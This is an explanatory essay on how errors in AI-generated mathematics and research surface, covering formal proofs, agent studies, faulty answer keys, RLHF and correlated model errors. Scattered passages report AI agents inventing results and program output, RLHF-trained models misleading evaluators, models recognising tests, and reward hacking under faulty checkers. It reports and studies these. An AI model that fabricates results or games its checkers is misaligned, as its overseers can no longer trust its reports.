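A proof can be correct while the claim that it solves an open problem is false. Thomas Bloom runs a website that tracks the hundreds of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. At the end of October 2025 it listed 685 of 1,105 as open, but some of these had been solved long before in papers that the site's contributors hadn't found. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke describe using the model to find published solutions to ten problems that the site had not marked as solved.

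In December 2025, Google DeepMind ran a mathematics agent on 700 Erdős problems then listed as open. The agent's checking step kept 212 answers as potentially correct, and a team of mathematicians reviewed them. The team reported answers to 13 of the problems, but solutions to 8 of these were already in the literature.

The January 2026 solution to Erdős problem 728 has held up better. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. Afterwards, a forum participant known as KoishiChan searched for an earlier human solution, a check most AI results never get, and found none. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) notes that KoishiChan had often found earlier solutions to problems that AI systems were said to have solved, so the unsuccessful search is fairly good evidence that none exists here.

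Lists of solved problems need rechecking too. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open and recently solved research problems, removed two entries after a second review. One problem already had an answer in the literature. The claimed solution to the other was a preprint that constructed a mathematical group, and the review found a symmetry of the group that refuted the solution. The preprint may have been human work, but AI-assisted solutions can fail in the same way. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) lists fifty such solutions and warns that some may later prove to contain errors or overlap with earlier work.

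### Results that are quick to confirm

Some of the most important AI results have been among the easiest to check. By July 2026 an AI model had helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra that if a certain determinant of a polynomial map is a nonzero constant, another polynomial map can undo it. A reader can check the counterexample by confirming that the determinant is a nonzero constant and that the map sends two different points to the same place, which means no map can undo it. The mathematician Terence Tao noted that this counterexample was extremely quick to verify but very unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search.

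Referees need more help checking longer proofs. AI agents have also solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, and the "dying percolation conjecture" about random networks. Both results come with formal proofs, so checking them doesn't depend on a referee following every step. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) applied the same standard to 68 open Erdős problems, giving AI systems a budget of $300 for each and formally verifying every solution. It selected the problems in advance, so its results count failures as well as successes, which announcements rarely do.

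Formal checking almost eliminates the delay in finding logical errors, but it doesn't establish whether the formal statement is the one mathematicians meant. Sawhney and Sellke also corrected a misprint in the statement of Erdős problem 1041. A machine-checked proof of a misprinted statement would be valid but wouldn't solve the intended problem.

In the blog post *Even more on AI and math*, a researcher reports that a colleague used AI to prove one of the researcher's own open problems. The proof was presumably correct, but handling it took long enough that the researcher fell behind on other work.

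### What experts found when they looked at once

Most research has neither a formal proof nor a known answer. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on such work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using unpublished papers by two teams of AI researchers. They gave each team's central question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of model use, plus computing power for experiments. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's paper as a conference referee would.

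The agents did all the engineering unaided, but the reviewers gave their papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. One project was to design a detector that flags when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data. The agent tried a few signals from inside the model, none of which worked, and concluded that no such signal could work, which the reviewer called "a huge leap".

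Later use would probably not expose that mistake soon. A working detector would refute the agent's paper, but researchers who believe a method can't work have little reason to try it. The reviewer noticed the problem immediately because he had spent months on the same question.

These agents' errors differed from those of the AI Scientist. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which helper agents misreported or invented results. The main agent, which had instructions to double-check their work, caught all five before the final draft. The remaining errors were mostly weak reasoning and poorly chosen data, which are harder to detect than a wrong number. But two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers had their own preferred approach and knew that an AI had written the papers. Rejection also means that a paper fell short of a conference's standard, not that its findings are false.

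Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector project with a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and the same budgets. The agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on testing different hypotheses. Its experiments were again too small, and it made no novel contribution, but it reported a negative finding instead of inventing a positive one.

Access to the underlying work also matters. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) audited AI research systems for faults such as data leakage between training and test sets, as in the pneumonia example. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) cite its results on a constructed set of cases in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* Auditors who saw only the manuscript judged 53.7% of the cases correctly, close to the 50% expected from a coin toss if half the cases were faulty. With records such as code and logs, they judged 81.5% correctly.

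Sometimes an AI agent repeats a human mistake. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) describes an agent that turned a published model of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, into software. The paper describing the model had left out a term for the tritium that a material releases as its defects heal. The agent left it out too, so the program overestimated how much tritium stays trapped. Automated checks alone did not reveal the error, which the developers found only through extensive testing and a human review that set out to find faults. In a second project, they asked the agent to read measurements off a published graph, and it invented some of them.

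### When the human answer was wrong

A check can also mark correct work as wrong, and AI systems are now good enough that this happens in practice. For *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), experts in theoretical physics supplied 50 unpublished research calculations, each with a numerical answer that is hard to guess. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. The best agent, running GPT-6 Astra, got 49 right.

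Only one of the agent's answers still counts as wrong, but Chandra and colleagues initially marked several more wrong. They went back to the experts who had supplied the problems, and in every case the expert found a subtle mistake in the original solution. The corrected solutions agreed with the agent's answers. The remaining failure is debatable, because the researchers concede that the intended solution plays on the wording of the question.

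The experts rechecked only the answers that differed from the agent's, so they would have missed any mistake that they and the agent had both made. Some experts had also used AI tools to solve their problems, which makes shared mistakes more likely. Still, two independent calculations rarely produce the same wrong number by chance, so the corrections are probably right.

Faulty answer keys matter more as AI systems get better. Suppose the key is wrong on 4 of a test's 50 questions, and a weak system and a strong system both answer those 4 correctly. If the weak system gets 20 other questions wrong, 4 of its 24 apparent errors (17%) are false alarms. If the strong system gets only one other question wrong, 4 of its 5 apparent errors (80%) are false alarms.

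The rate of bad answers may be higher than four in 50 in some fields. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) used a benchmark of questions about gene activity in single cells. For 22 of the questions, a statistic calculated from the supplied data could settle the answer. In 4 of those 22 (18%), the data did not support the official answer, so an agent that analysed the data correctly would have lost points. The First Proof organisers guarded against this problem in their second round by having an expert referee each human solution first, and the referees' comments led to revisions in some of the solutions.

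### Which errors surface quickly

The cases differ mainly in what a checker needed.

| AI output | What the check needed | Time to the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| AI CUDA Engineer's kernels | The code and a graphics chip | Less than a month |
| OpenAI's proof for First Proof's second question | Experts, one of whom had already solved the problem | At most six days |
| Solutions in First Proof's second round | About a day and a half of expert time each | About a week |
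| AI Scientist's manuscripts | The code, and researchers who knew the topic | During the study |
| Agents' papers in Kirgis and colleagues' study | Someone who had spent months on the same question | During the study |

Errors are easiest to detect in software and mathematics, because a kernel's output is either right or wrong and a computer can check a formal proof. They are nearly as easy to detect in numerical physics, provided someone works out the answer independently and is willing to doubt their own solution. In empirical AI research, where the question is often whether the evidence supports the conclusion, a team found the faults because it had arranged to look for them.

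None of these checks required a new laboratory experiment. Retesting 45 claims about fly immunity took nine laboratories, so errors in AI-generated biology or chemistry will probably take longer to find, even if they are just as common.

The delays in the table are shorter than is typical for AI-generated research as a whole. Famous claims are heavily over-represented among the known errors, because a company that announces a hundredfold speed-up attracts people who want to test it. Neither the table nor the kernel data yet includes errors that take years to surface.

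The organised tests avoid the bias towards fame, but their creators needed problems with checkable answers. Chandra and colleagues point out that in physics such a problem appears only late in research, after someone has built a theory and found the right question to ask. The news therefore over-represents spectacular claims and the benchmarks over-represent checkable ones, while an ordinary AI-written paper makes a modest claim and has no known answer to check it against. The closest examples here are the seven manuscripts that Beel's team examined and the two papers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues. In both studies, the errors came to light only because the researchers went looking for them.

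## Why errors in AI research may be harder to find than human errors

Errors may be harder to find in AI research than in human research, according to a May 2026 paper by Bowkis and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute. The paper is about alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The researchers set aside deliberate sabotage by AI agents and give five reasons why even unintentional errors would be hard to spot. Training agents to win human approval leaves in place the errors that reviewers miss. Agents make mistakes that people wouldn't make. Their outputs share the same flaws. They can produce more evidence than anyone can untangle. Finally, some of their arguments may be beyond human understanding.

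### What training for approval leaves behind

Developers often train models on human feedback. People rate a model's outputs, and training makes the model produce more of what they rate highly. An error lowers the rating only if a rater notices it, so the model learns to avoid the kinds of errors that raters notice but not the kinds they miss.

Suppose 100 outputs contain 10 errors that are easy to find and 10 that are hard to find. Reviewers discover 80% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Training then removes each kind in proportion to how often reviewers discover it.

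| | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy errors | 10 | 2 | −80% |
| Hard errors | 10 | 9 | −10% |
| All errors | 20 | 11 | −45% |
| Errors that reviewers discover | 9 | 2.5 | −72% |

Training has reduced the number of errors in the outputs, but the number of known errors has fallen much faster because the chance that reviewers discover a given error has dropped from 45% to 23%. Someone who still assumed 45% would estimate from the 2.5 known errors that there are about 6 in total, when there are 11. A second round of the same training would leave 8.5 errors, and reviewers would discover only about one of them.

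In this example, training only removes errors, but it could also teach a model to disguise them. If half of the eight easy errors turned into hard ones instead of disappearing, 15 errors would remain. The true number of errors would have fallen by 25%, and the number discovered by 68%.

The example also assumes that later checkers have the same blind spots as the reviewers. If replication instead exposed half of the errors of each kind, it would find 10 errors before training and 5.5 afterwards, a drop of 45%, which matches the true improvement. Late discovery is therefore most informative when it comes from new data or real use rather than from more people reading the same text. A reward model (a model that learns to predict verdicts and is then used to train another model) could bring the problem back if the late verdicts it learned from consistently missed certain kinds of error.

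Human researchers also want approval and learn what reviewers object to. Bowkis and colleagues claim only that AI research is more heavily optimised for approval than human research is. That is plausible, since a researcher gets a handful of reviews a year, while a model can train on many thousands of ratings.

### Experiments on training for approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens in practice. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback. They trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. People had three minutes to judge each answer, or ten to judge each program.

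Across three versions of the experiment, training the model raised the share of its outputs that people approved by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share that were correct barely changed. The evaluators' error rate rose by 7 to 16 points. They accepted 30% of the original model's wrong programs and 48% of the trained model's. The original model's wrong programs usually failed the first test an evaluator wrote, but the trained model's were harder to read and could pass every test. The evaluators spent slightly more time on the trained model's programs, so they hadn't become careless.

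Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and found a serious flaw in part of this evidence, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* Training had cut each story off after 482 tokens (words or parts of words), although the stories averaged about 5,000. In roughly 87% of cases, the model couldn't have worked out the answer from what remained. The reward model was never given the story, so it could only reward arguments that sounded right.

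Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the three versions with the full stories, a newer model and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it stayed at about 50%. They did not repeat the human evaluations or the programming experiment, in which training had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, they write that they would be somewhat surprised if the cuts explained most of the programming result. In a reply included there, Wen's team argues that many companies also truncate inputs and that real reviewers can't read long documents in the time they have.

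The original result is therefore weak evidence about ordinary training, but better evidence about cases where neither the model nor its judge has enough information to tell what is true. A referee who sees a paper but not its code or data is in a position similar to the judge's.

A more controlled experiment supports the selection effect. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic with an automatic checker that they deliberately made faulty. Random mistakes by the checker mostly just slowed learning. In another version, the checker accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one. Within about 50 training steps, nearly all the model's remaining errors were ones the checker accepted. The model's true accuracy stalled below the level it reached with a correct checker.

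*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) found a similar pattern across 58 studies. Models can tolerate a lot of random error. In one study, a model scored 72% on a mathematics test when the training signal was reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 76% when the signal was always right. Errors that a model can learn to trigger are more dangerous, even if they are rare at first. A few predictable blind spots in late verdicts could therefore do more harm than many random false alarms.

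Evidence on whole research papers is less clear. *AppliedScientist* (2026) describes a system that revised 30 human-written papers with advice from an AI reviewer. The reviewer's average score rose from 5.37 for the originals to 6.53 for the best revisions. A second AI reviewer's scores also rose, which the paper presents as a sign of real improvement. But in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026), two AI reviewers' scores correlated more strongly with each other (0.49) than AI scores did with human scores (0.15). Liu and colleagues also cite an experiment in which rewording a paper changed its score without changing what it reported. Someone would have to check the claims in the revised papers to find out whether the revisions made them more accurate.

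More capable models may also make errors that are harder to find. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had AI models check each other's solutions to problems with known answers. One checker caught 68% of a weaker model's wrong mathematics solutions but only 17% of a stronger model's. Weak models often contradicted themselves, while strong ones made an early mistake and then reasoned consistently from it. *Hard2Verify* (2025) likewise found that a weaker model's errors were easier to identify in difficult, open-ended mathematics. Newer checkers probably catch more, but a detection rate measured on one model's errors may greatly overestimate how many of its successor's errors would be caught.

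### Mistakes that people wouldn't make

Bowkis and colleagues' example of an inhuman mistake is naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested. They also note that models can sometimes tell who wrote a text from subtle clues. A model might therefore recognize an AI-written test by its style, and few human reviewers would think to check for this.

One of the faulty checkers in Egashira and colleagues' study accepted any answer that contained the word "python". The model trained with this checker learned to write what looked like Python code, followed by a block of "output" with an arbitrary number in it, although it had never run the code. Its final accuracy was below 1%, compared with about 86% for a model trained with a correct checker. When a person shows a program and its output, readers usually assume that the person ran the program, so a reviewer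 might check the code and trust the number.

The researchers planted that fault, so the experiment doesn't show how often such mistakes occur in real research. Some unfamiliar mistakes may also be hard to find only the first time. Once reviewers know that a model invents program output, they can rerun every program and compare the results. Similarly, once they know that it fabricates citations, they can look up each one.

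### One flaw in many papers

Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten AI-written papers that each give evidence that a new model isn't scheming. Suppose a reader starts out thinking that the model is equally likely to be safe or scheming, and each paper's result is three times as likely if the model is safe. If the papers are independent, the chance that the model is scheming falls to 1 in 59,050 (3¹⁰ + 1). But if all ten assume the same theory of how AI agents behave, and would all be wrong if the theory is false, they count as one piece of evidence and the chance falls only to 1 in 4. If the reader then learns that the theory is false, the chance returns to 1 in 2.

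An error shared by ten papers can stay hidden for years until a single discovery overturns all of them, whereas ten unrelated errors would probably be found one at a time, if at all. A system's record could therefore go from no known errors to many in a day, even though its work was equally bad all along.

Human researchers share assumptions too, but AI models seem to share more of their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers to judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, the number of independent judges they are worth is

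k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

The nine models' errors were correlated (φ = 0.39), so together they were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Adding any number of similar models could not raise this above 1/φ, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges of the same accuracy. On the same kinds of task, panels of ten people were equivalent to four to six independent judges. Ten papers whose errors were as correlated as these models' would count as about two independent papers.

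In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of three AI models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between people. Both studies show that models have common blind spots, but they used short questions, so they don't show how strongly errors in whole research papers are correlated.

Having one company's model check another's helps less than it might seem. If two checkers wrongly accept a false claim with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept it with probability

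p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

If two models each accept 10% of false claims, both accept 1% when their errors are independent and 4.2% when the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.36. Lowering ρ to 0.26 still leaves 3.3%. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) found such a drop when they paired models from different families instead of the same family. They used each model's internal activity to judge which claims it accepted. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly when they used a second method of reading the models.

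Better models don't necessarily solve the problem of shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models' errors were more correlated, so as models improve, they may make fewer errors but have more of the remaining ones in common.

Some shared errors can be detected even when nobody knows the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues give models pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72." If two models accept both claims, they must share an error. But if both accept only the false claim, their answers look the same as agreement on the true one.

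### Too much evidence, and arguments too hard to follow

A reader can check whether ten papers share a dataset or an assumption by comparing 45 pairs. With 1,000 papers there are 499,500 pairs, and a group of papers can be dependent even when no two of them are. These dependencies can also change. If a new model learns to manipulate its own training, every paper that assumed models couldn't do this becomes unreliable at once. Bowkis and colleagues consider having an agent pick a few key papers for people to read, but then people have to trust the agent's choice.

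This reason rests more on argument than on measurements. The problem may also be partly avoidable. Medical reviews list the trials they pool, and if AI agents similarly recorded every dataset, method and assumption they relied on, a computer could trace many of the links, though it would miss assumptions that nobody had noticed making.

The claim that some arguments will exceed human understanding applies mainly to future systems. An AI might defend a safety method using a concept it had invented from patterns in more data than anyone could read. A reviewer then could not check the concept or the conclusion.

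The closest evidence comes from AI checkers judging solutions to problems they can't solve themselves. Zhou and colleagues found that checkers often work out their own answer and compare it with the one they are judging. In 39% of the cases where checkers wrongly rejected a correct solution to a hard problem, they had made a mistake in their own answer. More capable checkers did little better on the hard problems. Human referees who lack the expertise to judge a piece of work may also make both kinds of error, rejecting good work and accepting bad work.

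Computers can check formal proofs, but this only partly helps because the statements being proved can be faulty. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five formal mathematics benchmarks that reported 4,833 flaws, including statements that were trivially true or impossible to prove.

### What makes AI research easier to check

AI research is easier to check than human research in some ways. A developer can log every command an agent runs and every result it discards, and can run the same agent again with one thing changed. If a reviewer suspects that an agent reached its conclusion only because its instructions mentioned a certain theory, she can remove the mention and repeat the project twenty times, whereas she can't make a human researcher forget the theory.

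Rerunning an experiment can still take a lot of computing time. Each of Chandna and colleagues' training runs needed eight high-end chips for about three days, and they could do only one run at a time. Reading code takes much less. A commenter on the LessWrong version asked the AI model Fable 5 to look for bugs in Wen's code, and it found the truncated inputs. It also listed other possible bugs, which the commenter hadn't checked. The critique was already public, so this was not a blind test.

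Developers can also search all of a model's outputs for a known failure. Suppose an agent has written 1,000 papers, and 40 of them contain the faulty data split from the pneumonia example. If each has a 2.4% chance of exposure, as in the earlier estimate for ordinary papers, outsiders will expose about one of the 40 on average, with a 62% chance of exposing at least one. If any exposure leads the developer to search the code of all the other papers, and the search finds 90% of the remaining cases, the expected number of exposed errors rises from about 1 to about 22. This works because the same model tends to repeat the same mistake, whereas different mistakes by 40 researchers would each have to be discovered separately.

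This works only if the developer has kept the code and logs, hears about the first error and searches for others like it. It also works best for errors with a recognisable form, such as a bad data split, which is visible in the code. One of the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study concluded from a few failed attempts that something was impossible, and no simple search would find every paper with that kind of error. Another AI model could read all the papers and look for such weak reasoning, though it might accept the same arguments.

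## Training models on verdicts that arrive late

Searching old papers for a known mistake makes it possible to correct them, but the model will keep making the mistake in new ones. To prevent that, a developer has to train the model on verdicts about its earlier work, and many of those verdicts arrive late or never.

### What waiting costs

Theorists model delay with a learner that makes one choice per round and finds out only some rounds later how good it was. The learner's regret is the gap between the total reward it earned and what it would have earned by making the single best choice every round. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) shows how much regret a delay can add.

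In the random setting, each option's rewards follow fixed odds, so a late verdict is as informative as a prompt one. The method keeps a queue of verdicts for each option, and a standard learning algorithm draws on these queues. When the algorithm needs a verdict that hasn't arrived, the learner repeats the same choice until one does. Delay increases regret by an amount that depends on how many verdicts are outstanding at once.

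Suppose an agent can analyse its data with method A, which gives a wrong result in 10% of papers, or method B, which does so in 30%. If no more than 100 verdicts on B are ever outstanding, delay adds at most 0.2 × 100 = 20 wrong papers on average, however many papers the agent writes.

In the adversarial setting, rewards can change in any way, as if an opponent chose them to mislead the learner. Here the method runs several copies of the algorithm, and each copy waits for its own verdict before choosing again. If at most G verdicts are outstanding, up to G + 1 copies share the n rounds, so each learns from only a fraction of the feedback. If f(n) is the upper limit on regret without delay, the limit with delay is

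(G + 1) × f(n / (G + 1))

For many algorithms f(n) grows with the square root of n, so delay multiplies the limit by √(G + 1). With 99 verdicts outstanding, the limit is ten times as high. Theorists have shown that an increase of this kind is unavoidable when the learner finds out how every option would have done. Joulani and colleagues could not show this for a learner that sees only the results of its own choices.

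Research is somewhere between the two settings. A flawed statistical test stays flawed, but questions and tools change, and a developer may replace a model before the verdicts on its work arrive.

In both settings, the harm from delay depends on the number of outstanding verdicts, and faster research has more of them. A scientist who writes four papers a year and waits three years for each verdict has 12 outstanding, while an agent that writes ten papers a day with the same wait has almost 11,000.

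These results also rest on two assumptions that don't hold for research. The first is that the average delay is finite. If nobody ever tests most papers, the number of outstanding verdicts grows for as long as the agent keeps writing. The second is that the delay is unrelated to the outcome. Evidence from online advertising suggests that slow cases are harder to predict. *Unbiased Delayed Feedback Label Correction for Conversion Rate Prediction* (2023) grouped purchases by how long after clicking on an advertisement the customer made them. Even a model trained on complete data predicted the slow purchases less well. An ordinary model, trained before all the purchases had come in, did increasingly worse than that model as the delay grew. If research errors behave similarly, a model trained on the first year's verdicts will mostly learn to avoid the errors that are easy to find, much as a model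 trained for reviewers' approval does.

### When no verdict has arrived

Advertisers have worked on missing verdicts for longer than AI developers. Twitter, for example, wants to predict which users will click on an advertisement, and a click may come a minute or a day after the user sees it. *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (Ktena, Myana et al., 2019) reports that delaying updates to the company's prediction model by even five minutes could be very damaging. But if the model trains immediately and counts every advertisement as a failure until someone clicks, it underestimates the click rate. In live tests, the best correction methods brought in 55% more revenue per thousand requests than the uncorrected method.

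Purchases can take up to a month. Chapelle's *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014) handles the delay with two models trained together. One estimates p, the chance that a user will ever buy. The other estimates how long buyers take, and assumes that their delays follow an exponential distribution with rate λ. If a user hasn't bought anything by time t, either the user never will or the purchase is still to come. The probability of seeing no purchase by then is therefore

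(1 − p) + p·e^(−λt)

Training uses what is known about each user and advertisement to find the values of p and λ that together best explain which users bought, when they bought, and which have not bought so far. The chance that a user who has not bought so far will still buy is the second term divided by the whole expression.

Suppose 20% of users eventually buy, after five days on average. A user who has bought nothing after one day still has a 17% chance of buying, so one day without a purchase is weak evidence that the user never will. After 15 days the chance is about 1%, and the model can safely count the user as a non-buyer. These figures come from the earlier formula for papers with no reported error, with p in place of e and 1 − e^(−λt) in place of d. Real delays don't always follow the exponential curve. *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction* (2018)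 notes that they are often periodic and vary in pattern from case to case, and proposes a version that doesn't assume any particular curve.

A developer could fit the same two models to papers and reported errors, but p would then be the chance that a paper is wrong and that someone will eventually show it. This differs from the shop's case because a shop records every purchase, including those nobody looks for, while an error is recorded only if someone finds it. If there are no false alarms, p equals e × c × s in the report's notation, and data on reported errors alone can't separate these three factors.

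Suppose an agent can work on either of two topics. On a popular topic, 10% of its papers are wrong and outsiders eventually expose 80% of the errors, so p is 8%. On an obscure topic, 40% are wrong and outsiders expose 2% of the errors, so p is 0.8%. Even if Chapelle's method estimated both values perfectly, a developer who rewarded the agent for a low p would push it towards the obscure topic, where it would have a tenth as many reported errors but four times as many actual ones. The agent could also lower p on a popular topic by making vague claims or using data that nobody else can obtain.

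Counting research as successful when no one has reported an error yet makes this worse, because it also rewards errors that people are about to find. But the example shows that the developer has to correct for which research gets tested as well as for delay.

Ktena and colleagues describe two methods that could help. One, inverse propensity weighting, weights each tested case by the inverse of its chance of being tested. If people test one in 50 papers on an obscure topic, each verdict there counts 50 times. This corrects for uneven testing if the developer knows every case's chance of being tested and none is zero, but a false alarm on that topic also counts 50 times.

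The other method, positive-unlabelled learning, treats a case without a verdict as partly positive and partly negative. In the earlier example, a paper with no verdict after three years had a 28% chance of being wrong, so training would count it as 0.28 of a wrong paper and 0.72 of a correct one. The usual version assumes that the known positives are a random sample of all positives. Known errors in research are not a random sample, because people test famous claims far more often than obscure ones.

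*Delay Complexity Dimension* (Gaikwad, 2026) measures what share of the information in a full set of verdicts a learner can still get, at best, when some verdicts are late or missing. When the two possible verdicts are equally likely, this share is at most about 2.5 times the share of cases that get a verdict in time. If 3% of 10,000 papers get one in time, the whole collection carries at most as much information as about 750 verdicts, even if the learner interprets every silence perfectly. When one verdict is much more common, silence can carry more information than this, or it can mislead the learner.

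According to the same theory, immediately labelling a random subset of cases increases the effective sample by the size of that subset. In the example, 300 verdicts arrive on their own, so 300 such labels would double the total. These guarantees assume the learner already knows how likely each silent case is to be positive. Gaikwad leaves open how to estimate that probability from incomplete data, which is the hardest part for research too.

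### Learning from papers whose fate is known

The main way to avoid waiting for a verdict is to train a reward model on papers old enough for their outcomes to be known. The model learns to predict how a paper eventually fared, and can then score new work immediately. The best-developed examples use citations as the outcome, because there are millions of them and they cost almost nothing to collect.

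In *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) used this method to train a model that proposes research ideas. They began with about a million open-access computer science papers published between 2010 and 2024. They divided each paper's citations, as of March 2026, by its age and sorted the papers into five bands, from at most 0.32 citations a year to 40 or more. They then sampled 100,000 papers fairly evenly across the bands and had a language model extract each paper's research goal and central idea, leaving out the results.

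Half of the sample went into training and testing the reward model, which reads a goal and an idea and predicts the citation band. It predicted the right band for 48.0% of test papers, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5 and about 20% for random guessing. It was within one band for 90.6%, compared with 75.3% for GPT-5. GPT-5 was not trained for this task, so the comparison mainly shows that a model can learn something from past citations.

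The other half trained the idea generator, a separate copy of the same small model, Qwen3-8B. Using different papers made it harder for the generator to score well by exploiting examples that the reward model had memorised. The generator first learned to reproduce the published idea for each goal. During reinforcement learning, it then wrote four ideas per goal, the reward model scored them, and training made ideas like the higher-scoring ones more likely.

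To test the result, Kale and colleagues gave three OpenAI models the generated idea and the published idea for each of 7,472 goals, and asked whether the generated one was impactful by comparison. By majority vote, they rated 30.7% of the original model's ideas as impactful. Training it to imitate published ideas lowered this share to 26.6%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 51.7%.

The judge models all rated the ideas higher after reinforcement learning, but their ratings differed widely. The share of ideas rated impactful after training was 81.8% with GPT-4.1 as the judge, 50.6% with GPT-4o and 19.9% with GPT-5.1. The improvement is therefore better supported than the claim that half of the ideas are impactful.

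Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, had earlier trained models on comparisons instead of bands. They built 720,341 pairs from 2.1 million papers, matching papers from the same field and period where one had clearly more citations. Their larger model picked the more cited paper in 82.7% of test pairs, up from 69.7% before training. It scored 83.1% on 904 pairs of papers published in 2025, after its training data ended. A model like this can also act as a judge to train an idea generator. The generator writes several ideas, the judge compares every pair of them, and each idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins.

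Matching the pairs by field and date keeps the model from scoring well merely by preferring older papers or larger fields. Kale and colleagues object that the paired papers still pursue different goals, so the model can learn which topics are popular instead of which ideas serve a given goal well. In one example that supports their objection, the model compared two AI papers and chose the one on optimisation algorithms because that topic seemed more enduring. Its reasoning also assumed that both papers had been well received.

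In *ReviewGuard*, Rasool, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to peer review. They first trained a model on human reviews of AI papers, then rewarded it for giving accepted papers ratings that matched their later citations. They tested it on 2,365 papers that a conference had rejected and another venue later published. The model's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.612 with citations, where 1 would mean that the ratings put the papers in the same order as their citations.

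The paper gives more prominence to a correlation of 0.776, compared with 0.492 for human reviewers. But this covers only the 1,000 papers that later received the most citations, and an editor can't know in advance which papers those will be. The model also missed most of the wrongly rejected papers it was meant to identify. It rated only 9.5% of the 211 rejected papers with at least 29 citations 7 or more out of 10, though human reviewers rated just 1.4% that highly.

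### Citations measure uptake

None of these three systems learns whether a paper is correct. People cite papers because they are useful, famous or fashionable, and a paper can be all of these even if its claims are false. With 168 citations in less than two years, the retracted *Nature* paper on the cost of climate change would easily fall into the top band used by Kale and colleagues. The studies of failed replications described earlier found that these failures reduce later citations little, if at all, so citation counts barely reflect replication results.

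Rasool and colleagues call citations a noisy measure of attention, separate from rigour and novelty, and advise against using their score to accept or reject papers. In a small blinded test on 40 submissions, reviews from their citation-trained model scored 3.84 for factual accuracy, compared with 3.92 for the version trained only on human reviews. The difference is too small to mean much, but the test gives no sign that learning to predict citations made the model's reviews more accurate.

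A model that optimises predicted citations may even learn to make false claims. Kale and colleagues present one of their trained generator's ideas, a method for detecting faked faces, as a success. In the generated description, the method achieves state-of-the-art results on two benchmarks and needs far fewer labelled examples than older methods, but nobody had run the experiment. The training data was supposed to exclude results, but some may have remained, and neither the reward model nor the judges could check the claimed results. One example doesn't show how common this is.

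The other weakness is that models did both the scoring and the judging. Kale's team used different models for the two jobs, which prevents the simplest form of circularity. But AI reviewers agree with one another more than with people, so different models may rate the same ideas highly for the same superficial reasons. The trained generator's ideas were more detailed and named more components, and all three judges may simply give higher ratings to detailed ideas. A better test would be to carry out randomly selected ideas from before and after training and compare the results, as in the experiment on AI and human ideas mentioned earlier.

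### Using replications and retractions instead

A reward model could learn from replications or retractions, which are better evidence of truth than citations are. Kale and colleagues name reproducibility as a possible future target, and Rasool and colleagues say that their system could use another measure in place of citations with no other changes. Enough examples are hard to find, however. The large SCORE replication programme produced verdicts on 164 papers, while Kale's reward model trained on about 35,000. Many of the SCORE verdicts also depend on the criterion for a successful replication.

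Retractions are more numerous, and the study of retracted medical trials covered 1,330. But an unretracted trial isn't necessarily sound, so only the bad examples have labels, and those were found partly because someone looked. A model trained to tell retracted trials from the rest may therefore learn what draws investigators' attention.

Software offers more data. VulnBERT, the model described earlier, was trained on Linux kernel bugs that were discovered late, and it is useful for deciding which code changes to examine first. Using it as a training reward would be riskier, because an AI programmer trained to avoid its warnings could learn to write bugs unlike the ones people have found before, instead of writing fewer bugs.

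A reward model for replication has the same problem. It might learn that studies with small samples often fail, which is useful for choosing studies to check. An agent could then raise its score by collecting more data, which would improve its research, or by reporting a larger sample than it had. If the reward model is given only the text, it would score the honest and false reports the same.

### Finished research as a test

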